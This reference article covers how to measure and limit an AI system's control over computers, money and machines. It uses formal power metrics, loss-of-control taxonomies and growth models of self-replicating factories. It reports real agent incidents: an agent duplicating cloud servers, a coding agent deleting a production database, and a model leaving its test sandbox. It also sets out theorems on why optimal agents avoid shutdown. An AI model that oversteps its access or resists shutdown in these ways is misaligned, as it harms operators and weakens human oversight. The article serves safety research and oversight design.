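# Measuring and Limiting an AI System's Control over Computers, Machines and Satellites

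## What it means for an AI system to control a resource

An AI system controls a resource when its output determines what the resource does, such as which programs a rented computer runs, where a sum of money goes or how a robot arm moves. Companies and individuals give AI systems this control every day because software that can do a job is more useful than software that can only describe it. Researchers and governments study how to measure, detect and limit this control because a system with more computers, money or machines than anyone intended could do more harm and be harder to stop.

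A case from May 2026 illustrates most of the distinctions that matter. Someone gave an AI agent (a model connected to tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks by itself) full access to an account with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers. The agent had a deadline to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run mostly on small servers. According to InfoQ (2026), a trade publication for software developers, the agent's plan called for five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services. The agent then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30. Amazon later cut the bill to $1,894. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, points out that the story relies on a write-up by the network engineer Lan Tian and on the operator's statements,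 which outsiders cannot check.

### Ownership, access and control

Amazon owned the machines throughout and the operator owed the money, but for about a day the agent determined how many machines ran and what they did. Effective control is therefore a more useful notion than ownership. It means what a system can in practice make a resource do, for how long and against how much resistance.

Access is only a part of that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, separate a system's access, meaning the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, meaning its authorisations to take particular actions. An agent may be able to reach a payment system without any authority to pay. When people give a system both, and can withdraw them, the system has delegated control.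 (Some papers use the phrase differently. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies it to a system that acts on its own estimate of what people would approve, without waiting for commands.)

A user can delegate purchases to an agent within set limits. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts and protects websites, announced that agents could open an account for a user, start a paid subscription, register a web address and put a site online. The user still has to accept the terms of service. The payments company Stripe supplies a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number, and by default Stripe caps spending at $100 a month with each provider. An agent that bought from ten providers could therefore spend $1,000 a month without exceeding the default caps.

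An AI system can also gain control of a resource through careless delegation. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, whose coding agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. The agent deleted a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, through an interface that Crane describes as unrelated to the task. The volume held the live customer database and the latest backups. Nobody had meant to give the agent the power to delete that data. Cutting an agent off afterwards does not restore what it deleted, and the newest backup that Crane could recover was three months old.

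Neither DN42 nor PocketOS comes close to control that people can no longer revoke. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole taxonomy on the difference between those two outcomes. Revoking control takes effort and time. An administrator can cancel one credential in a minute, but finding and wiping copies of a program on machines in many countries could take months, and nobody might know when the work was finished.

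### Models, weights and chips

An agent is built around a model, a network of simple processing units that developers train on large amounts of data. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are called weights, and anyone who can copy the file that stores them and run it has, for practical purposes, the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet.

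A model by itself only turns input into output. To build an agent, developers give the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a command line, and add software that feeds the result of each action back into it.

Models run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Operators keep thousands of them in data centres, buildings that supply the power and cooling the chips need. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, so an agent would need only a modest number of machines to run a copy of itself, but an enormous number of chips to train a successor from scratch.

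Every agent also depends on chips that someone controls. If the model runs in its developer's data centre, the developer can stop the agent by ending the service, even if the agent can use accounts elsewhere. Once a copy of the weights runs on a machine the developer doesn't control, the developer can no longer stop the agent this way.

### Five questions for the evidence

There is no accepted index of an AI system's control over resources. Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree on which capabilities a system would need to escape control, or at what level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale based on seven warning signs, one of which is the unauthorised acquisition of resources. The scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any sign, to level 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work.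 The lower levels rise as a sign goes from appearing only in research to appearing in isolated incidents in real use, and then in repeated ones. This is a sensible way to grade warnings, but it does not measure how much a system controls, so an agent that quietly held a thousand machines might count as one isolated incident.

The following five questions are this reference's own working list, and the DN42 case shows how each applies.

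1. How much does the system control? The unit may be dollars, chips, machines or robots. The DN42 agent's first set-up came to 240 virtual processors.
2. Can people take it back, and at what cost? The operator stopped the agent and was left with the bill.
3. How long does it last? The useful measure is persistence, the time that a copy or a foothold keeps running while people try to remove it. The DN42 agent ran for about a day, but nobody was trying to remove it, so the case gives no reading of persistence at all.
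4. How fast does it grow? For a stock such as robots, the measure is the doubling time. For copies of a program, it is the reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it. Above 1, the population grows. The DN42 machines multiplied through repeated deployment, which is growth of a sort, though no agent copied itself.
5. Who can see it? Detection lag is the time between an unauthorised action and the moment the responsible people learn of it. The DN42 operator had authorised the account but not a bill of that size, and learned of it after a day, from a card charge.

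An AI system can control a lot of resources and still be easier to stop than one that controls very little. A trading system may direct billions of dollars under constant supervision and stop when someone presses a button, while a single copy of a model on a forgotten server controls almost nothing and might run for years.

### Degrees of lost control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence. Its definition of persistence is broader than the one in the list above, covering both how hard it is to prevent further unintended actions by the system and how hard it is to interrupt the harm already under way.

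Stix and colleagues' mildest category is deviation, an event that causes some harm but is easy to contain. They do not count it as loss of control. In one of their examples, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The DN42 and PocketOS cases also fit this category. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal while the administrators pull machines offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

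The boundaries come from a survey of the literature. Out of 130 works the team extracted 40 scenarios of lost control, and only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four strict. The line between deviation and bounded loss lies at about $1.4 billion, which is a US government threshold from 2011 for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. A formula then converts dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

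$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

The threshold scores about 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at some $30 billion, scores about 71, and the DN42 bill would score 26. Because the scale is logarithmic, the gap of about 36 points between the bill and the threshold means the threshold is more than 200,000 times the bill.

Stix and colleagues weaken this chart by using the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, which they do because the scenarios seldom contain enough detail to separate them. The chart therefore has no place for an event that causes little financial damage but is nearly impossible to end, such as a small hidden copy of an AI system that keeps running. They acknowledge that money is an imperfect proxy and that none of the boundaries is exact. The three categories are more useful than the scores.

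Official definitions differ on what counts as losing control of an AI system. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that would include an agent that ignores one instruction, whereas the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not. Stix and colleagues also warn that people may lose control gradually, so that nobody can say exactly when it happened.

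This gradual change is typical of passive loss of control. People hand decisions to AI systems because competitors do the same or because the systems have earned trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, by contrast, the system evades or opposes human oversight, for instance by concealing its actions or disabling a monitor. A person could also instruct the system to undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, though it judges current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control.

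Most available tests concern active loss. Passive loss would be hard to detect with them because all permissions and contracts would be valid. For example, a company could still have the legal right to withdraw a system's authority but no longer employ anyone able to do the system's work.

### Why resources matter to the argument

The standard reason to expect an AI system to gather resources that nobody told it to gather is that more resources help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this idea, which is called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful both to a system looking for a cancer drug and to one making paperclips, so somebody who knows nothing about an agent's final goals could still predict some of its intermediate ones. The DN42 agent's plan for five large machines is a modest example, since a scan with a deadline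 goes faster on more hardware, though the duplicates look like a mistake.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that they will, but doubts how useful it is for prediction. One often cannot tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing its goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. His analysis also assumes an ideal agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value on a fixed scoring of outcomes, which trained models don't necessarily do.

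Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usefulness of power to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that language models also show a good grasp of morality. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it gave the right moral reasons for refusing.

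That exchange is weak evidence about conduct. According to Crane, after the agent deleted the PocketOS database, it accurately listed the safety rules it had broken, so a model can evidently state a rule that an agent built on it does not follow. Thorstad's logical point still holds. A result about ideal agents cannot show that trained models will gather resources, although pointing out this gap does not show that they won't. The concern also does not depend entirely on a drive for power, since a loose instruction and an open account were enough to run up the DN42 bill.

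Evidence on loss of control has been thin so far. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the evidence leans that way but has serious flaws; the label is not a probability. They rate autonomous replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, as only "speculative" because the two studies they found disagree. The systems in their sample date from mid-2025 or earlier, and none of the 19 studies received a high grade for how well its findings would carry over to real use.

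## Formal measures of control and power

Researchers need a definition of power that yields a number to test the claim that agents gather power. The two main measures they use are empowerment and POWER, which is capitalised to distinguish it from the everyday word. Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, while POWER measures how well the agent could do on average across many possible goals. A third proposal, from 2025, grades whole AI systems on a scale inspired by one for civilisations.

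### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the signal going in and its later sensor readings as the signal coming out. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is what its sensors read afterwards. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information the action provides about the reading. The maximum is over every probability distribution $p(a)$ the agent could use to choose its actions. The formula therefore measures only potential influence, as the overview *Empowerment* (2013) explains, and an agent that never acts can still have a lot of it.

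An agent that can set three switches independently and observe their positions can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states that perfect control over N distinguishable states amounts to log₂ N bits, so this agent has 3 bits of control. If a person vetoes every change to one switch, the agent can produce only four outcomes and has 2 bits of control.

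The effect of partial resistance is less intuitive. Suppose all three switches start off, and whenever the agent turns one on, a person turns it back off half the time. The capacity drops by about two thirds, to about 0.32 bits per switch, or just under 1 bit for all three. Yet half of the agent's attempts to turn a switch on still succeed. Bits measure how reliably an agent can choose an outcome, not how much it can change.

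Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. This is a problem for safety, because an agent could delete files it cannot check later, and the measure would not count that ability. An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring the actual state of the world instead of what the agent senses.

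Deciding which outcomes are worth counting is harder. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot assistant that tries to maximise the empowerment of a person with four possible goals and three time steps. Under one robot policy, the person can flip any one of seven useless toggles at each step, or none, which gives 8 choices per step and 9 bits of empowerment in total. Under the other, the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never, which gives 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. The assistant would choose the first policy because it gives more bits, and the person would reach none of their goals.

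### Estimates for language-model agents

An agent that reads and writes text has too many possible observations to count. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) train a network to turn each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. They then compare how well the network can pick out the true later state with and without knowing the action. The difference estimates how much information the action carried about that state. In two small text games where they could also compute the true value directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

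Effective empowerment leaves out the maximum in the empowerment formula and uses the agent's actual behaviour. An agent that held administrator rights but never used them would score low, so this version is a poor measure of control that an agent has but does not use.

Song and colleagues mainly want a measure of capability that needs no hand-written goals. On WebArena, a set of sandboxed websites, effective empowerment rose with task performance in three of four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but showed no relationship in the fourth. The correlation was only 0.39 when all the WebArena comparisons were pooled. In a customer-service test on retail tasks, the relationship reversed because the smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls and got varied error messages.

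One experiment bears more directly on control. The agent had to find login details and sign in to a shop's administration panel before it could do its task. GPT-4o with a one-step memory managed this in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True mutual information cannot be negative; the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The estimate rose when the agent gained access, although nobody had set up the estimator to treat logging in as important.

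The open-weight model Qwen2.5 left the sandbox for real external websites in 40% of its runs on the Reddit tasks. This raised its empowerment score even though it failed the tasks. Song and colleagues reasonably call the score inflated as a measure of capability, but a measure used to detect unwanted control should register when an agent leaves its test environment.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A goal is a reward function $R$ that gives every state a number. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the best possible policy collects from state $s$ onwards, when each step of delay multiplies a reward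 by the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. POWER averages this over goals drawn from a distribution $D$:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it cannot influence. The fraction in front turns the total reward into an average per step.

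Suppose every state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets whatever that state happens to be worth, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there picks the best, and the highest of three draws averages 3/4. With $n$ options, the chance that all the draws fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the average maximum is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

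Treating each setting of the three switches as a state gives this comparison:

| Switches under veto | Outcomes left | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 bits | 8/9 |
| One | 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 |
| Two | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |

The first veto reduces the agent's bits by a third but its POWER by only a tenth. Going from a thousand options to a million adds less than 0.001 to POWER. With these uniform draws, POWER is quite good for telling a trapped agent from a free one, but hardly any use for telling a free agent from one with enormous resources.

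### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" here refers to the possible ways of shuffling any given reward function's rewards among the states. For example, if an agent can end up shut down, in state A or in state B, and the three have different rewards, there are six ways to shuffle those rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four.

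The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, with the same structure but different states, then ending up in the larger set is optimal for at least as many shuffles of the rewards among states as ending up in the smaller one. A shut-down agent has one long-run outcome and a running agent usually has several, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, death leads to a single frozen screen, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes open. Staying alive therefore tends to be optimal even for reward functions that look nothing like the game's score.

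The proofs assume that the world is finite and that the agent observes it completely and acts optimally. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. The proofs count every shuffle equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. Moving towards higher POWER is also not always optimal. In one environment they construct, a step towards a POWER of 3/4, instead of 2/3, is optimal for only a third of the random goals. They also caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

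### Optimal agents and trained agents

No real model is optimal. Someone could follow a policy of buying the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. In an appendix to the original paper, Turner and colleagues therefore offer a version of POWER that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. If an agent could reach five final states but has discovered only three, its POWER with uniform draws is 3/4 instead of 5/6. A more capable model can thus gain control without new permissions by finding more of the options it already had.

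Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent act optimally. The agent need only be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its goal or some other parameter can redirect its choices. Krakovna and Kramar apply this to training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Many different goals may fit an agent's training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar show that changing the goal can steer an agent away from shutdown in a new situation without altering the rewards it received in training, and conclude that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. They assume, however, that training gives the agent a goal.

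Turner now considers optimal policies, the frame of his first paper, a misleading way to think about alignment. He argues that trained policies do not optimise reward. In his account, reward acts during training much like a setting for how strongly each example changes the network, and it need not become the network's goal. He prefers the 2022 paper, which he thinks has a chance of applying to realistic training.

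Tarsney separately objects that the theorems assume an agent that maximises, or has trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards earned step by step. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the support for power-seeking as limited to optimal policies, learned goals under stated assumptions, and gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. It is still unknown whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a loss. The theorem shows that an agent needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown, but it does not give the probability that any particular trained model will avoid it.

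### A Kardashev-style scale for AI systems

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they could extract. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) borrows the idea of levels but does not measure energy. A system gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of its world model, and economic throughput. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean, so one low score lowers it sharply. With the default weights, a system that scores 0.1 on planning and 0.9 on every other axis gets about 0.72.

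The levels run from 0 (fixed automation) to 5 (systems that beat teams of experts), with language-model agents that use tools at level 1. Level 2 requires a system to keep improving for at least seven days in one domain, and to hold at least 80% of its baseline index for a week while software changes around it and nobody patches it. At level 3, the system must also find and integrate a new tool by itself. Chojecki calls these maintenance and expansion tests "closure", which differs from the closure of a factory that makes its own parts. A theorem states that level 3 systems eventually reach level 5, but it assumes most of that conclusion by requiring every axis below its threshold to keep rising at no less than some minimum rate.

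This scale measures performance relative to the resources a system uses. Chojecki defines self-improvement as capability gained per unit of resources used, and economic throughput as tasks per hour divided by cost per hour. A system that does 100 tasks an hour for $50 therefore gets the same throughput score as one that does 10,000 an hour for $5,000, though the second has a hundred times the budget.

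The index also gives odd results at the low end. Levels 0 and 1 both specify a self-revision score of zero, and a zero on any weighted axis makes the whole index zero, so an agent that ran a national power grid but never modified itself would score 0. The scale is a detailed attempt to grade capability, but it does not measure what a system controls.

### Three breakers in a data centre

An agent that can operate three circuit breakers in a data centre, each supplying a hall full of AI chips, has 3 bits of empowerment. So does a second agent, running the same model, that can operate three lamps in the office next door. Better sensors in the halls would not increase the first agent's empowerment, because eight possible commands cannot reliably produce more than eight distinguishable results. Chojecki's scale would also give both agents the same score, because it tests the system on a fixed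 set of tasks and both agents are the same system.

With uniform draws, both also have a POWER of 8/9. An evaluator could distinguish them by averaging over goals for which the chips matter more than the lamps, but the result would then depend on that choice of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that even the shut-down state has maximal POWER if being in it is the only goal in the distribution.

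Staff also complicate the calculation. If a technician always resets a breaker within ten minutes, the agent has 3 bits of empowerment over the next minute but none over the state of the breakers an hour later, even though ten minutes without power could interrupt whatever the chips were computing. Calculating either number requires a model of the technician's behaviour. Fixed probabilities are a poor fit for real technicians, who may become suspicious after the first outage or fall asleep. An agent might also persuade a technician not to reset the breaker, and Song and colleagues note that empowerment leaves out influence over other people's beliefs and decisions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several agents that respond to one another.

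### What an operator can count

Counting the options that remain after people respond is useful, even though an exact figure for a working data centre is probably out of reach. An operator can list the actions that would have serious consequences, then cross out those that need a person's approval and those that a person could undo in time to prevent the damage. The remaining actions are a better guide to effective control than a list of permissions. If one of the three breakers needs approval, two remain. The ten-minute reset removes a breaker from the list only if the centre can tolerate a ten-minute outage and someone will notice the outage.

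A list of the actions an agent can take should record how many megawatts, dollars or machines each action affects, because counting actions alone would treat switching a lamp as equal to switching a breaker. The list needs updating whenever the agent gets a new credential or a better model. Someone also has to test what the credentials can actually reach, since PocketOS discovered the reach of its own only when it lost its database.

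The operator can also count what people are still able to do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build on a measure by Heitzig and Potham that starts from a list of goals a person might have and estimates the probability $C_g$ that the person would attain each one if they tried:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

In Heitzig and Potham's version, the exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble. For example, the staff might have three goals: stopping the agent, cutting its network access and restoring the last clean backup, with success probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5. With $\zeta = 2$, their score is about 1.04, against 1.58 if all three were certain. If the agent then gains a way to delete the backup, the score falls to 0.86, even though the staff have lost no authority. Without drills to measure them, these probabilities are guesses.

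## Models of machines that build machines

Empowerment and POWER both describe an agent that directs a fixed set of machines. If some of those machines could build more machines, the agent's reach would grow even if nobody gave it control of anything new, and the most important number would be the time the machines take to double in number. Nobody has built a factory that can do this unaided. The evidence is a proof that machines can in principle reproduce, a 1980 design for a factory on the Moon, estimates of how fast an automated economy could copy itself, and production figures for today's robots.

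### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine could copy itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a 1980 summer study, describes the two models he left. In the kinematic model, a machine moves around in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the instructions call for it, and throws it back if they don't. It joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate of itself. The duplicate's tape is blank, so the parent copies its own tape onto it and switches the new machine on.

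Von Neumann's self-copying machine uses its tape in two ways. It follows the instructions on the tape to build the body of the new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself. This answers an old objection that such a machine would need a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

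Von Neumann wanted a model he could analyse mathematically, and his colleague Stan Ulam suggested using a grid. In this cellular model, each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann proved that a pattern on the grid can work as a general-purpose computer and build any machine that can be made from the available parts. It can therefore build a copy of itself if it is given its own description.

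The proof does not specify where the parts come from, and how much work a machine must do to reproduce depends on what counts as a part. The NASA team imagined a robot that is complete except for one fuse. A second robot that inserts the fuse has "reproduced", though it has done almost nothing. Claims about robots building robots can therefore mean anything from inserting the fuse to mining the ore.

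### Closure

The lunar design starts with a 100-ton "seed" factory that uses only local materials and established processing methods. It is meant to grow into a plant that can mine, manufacture and copy itself. The NASA team calls the central difficulty "closure", meaning whether the factory can provide all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs to operate. Freitas (1981) discusses closure for materials quantitatively. Quantities matter because a factory that can make steel, but less than a copy needs, has not achieved closure.

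Closure is often easiest to state as a share, but the share can mislead. Suppose a plant has 10,000 robots and could double that number every ten months if it had all the parts. It makes 95% of each new robot by mass and buys the rest, including every chip. Chips for 500 robots arrive each month. The number of new robots per month is then

$$\min\left(gN,\ \frac{C}{c}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of robots, $g$ is the monthly growth rate that the plant could manage by itself, $C$ is the number of chips that arrive each month and $c$ is the number of chips in a robot. Here $gN$ starts at about 690, so the chips set the pace from the first month. The first doubling takes 20 months, the second takes 40 and the third takes 80. After five years the plant has 40,000 robots, whereas a fully closed plant would have 640,000.

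Raising the in-house share from 95% to 99% would not speed up growth if the remaining 1% still included the chips. If chip deliveries grew by 10% a year, the robot population would eventually grow at the same rate, doubling about every seven years. The chip supplier can also stop this growth by ending deliveries, although the robots already at work would keep running.

Physical growth is slower than the spread of software and easier to interrupt, because a copied factory needs every one of its parts, while a copied program needs only an existing computer. A factory with high closure can also still be under human control. The lunar factory, for example, was to be controlled remotely and remain reprogrammable from Earth.

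### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the group Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the loop to begin after AI systems can automate cognitive work, and to go through three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let software monitor their work and give advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough factors: 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs. The first factor is based on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the second on a similar comparison between firms.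 Multiplying them probably counts some gains twice, because firms do well partly by employing good workers. The factor for office workers is not based on a study.

The second stage is fully autonomous factories. A large collection of machines would make parts for other machines, and the collection would reproduce as a whole, although no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

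For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour. The first compares the value a factory produces with what the factory cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment (the note prints billions by mistake), so plant and equipment take about two years to produce their own value. Better management by AI systems might cut this time by a factor of two to four, while slow construction would lengthen it. They estimate a doubling time of a year or less. The calculation counts only the manufacturers' own plant and equipment, although manufacturers also depend on power stations and mines.

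The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively as an average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years, because growth at that pace would require building new factories very quickly. Removing the cost of human cognitive work brings the figure down to about a year. They put less weight on this method. The note's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years".

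Growth could then speed up, because robots usually get cheaper as factories make more of them. From cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. They argue that the population could eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but not that factories can build robots that fast. The most aggressive version of the calculation gives a doubling time of under one second, which is a good reason not to take the far end of the extrapolation literally.

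### The estimate from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has produced a more detailed estimate. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) concludes that physical output could double roughly every year once machines do all the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. The calculation is in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

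An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for steel in the column for cars gives the dollars of steel used to make each dollar of cars. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the US government publishes a detailed table every five years, most recently for 2017. Other government tables record how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how quickly they wear out.

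A made-up economy with two industries, machinery and electricity, shows how a growth rate follows from such tables. In a year it makes $100 of machinery, using up $20 of that machinery as parts and $20 of electricity. The machinery industry needs $100 of equipment, and the power stations need $80 because generating electricity takes more equipment per dollar of output. If nothing wears out, the remaining $80 of new machinery is added to a stock of $180, so the economy can grow by 44% a year. If electricity required no equipment, the same $80 would be added to a stock of $100, and growth would be 80%. The equipment needed to generate electricity therefore nearly halves the growth rate, even though electricity is only a sixth of output.

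Binder does the same with 398 industries. In matrix form the calculation is

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

where $x$ lists the output of each industry, $Ax$ is what the industries use up as inputs, $Dx$ replaces what wears out, and $gKx$ is new equipment and buildings for growth at rate $g$. Nothing goes to consumers. The solution is the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, along with the mix of industries that allows it. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the same von Neumann. A rate of $g$ gives a doubling time of $0.693/g$ years, so 0.56 corresponds to about 1.2 years.

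*The AI Industrial Explosion* then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the annual growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Added to the calculation | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
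| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The yearly doubling therefore requires reinvesting nearly all output. If people consume a substantial part of it, doubling takes two or three years, which is still very fast for an economy. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would increase reinvestment.

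The most important premise is full automation of everything these industries do, including construction, maintenance and mining. Binder himself says current systems are not close to AGI. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. That seems right, but it also means the tables provide no evidence on whether or when full automation will happen.

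The result also applies to an economy that has already shifted toward machinery, which makes up 1.1% of US output today and 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix. Binder finds that, starting from today's economy, overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

The cost of robots matters more than his article suggests. The article states that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. In the series, multiplying both the cost of robots and the computing needed per worker by ten lowers the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

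Data for other rich countries give similar rates with free labour, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, once Binder excludes distorted figures for Ireland and the United Kingdom. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is less reassuring, because the two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder in their note for suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory cost.

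All of these figures are based on fixed production methods. In a later part, *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets firms switch to cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and to older, more labour-intensive methods, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder describes that part as a grab bag of effects, each uncertain.

### What factories make today

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

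| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
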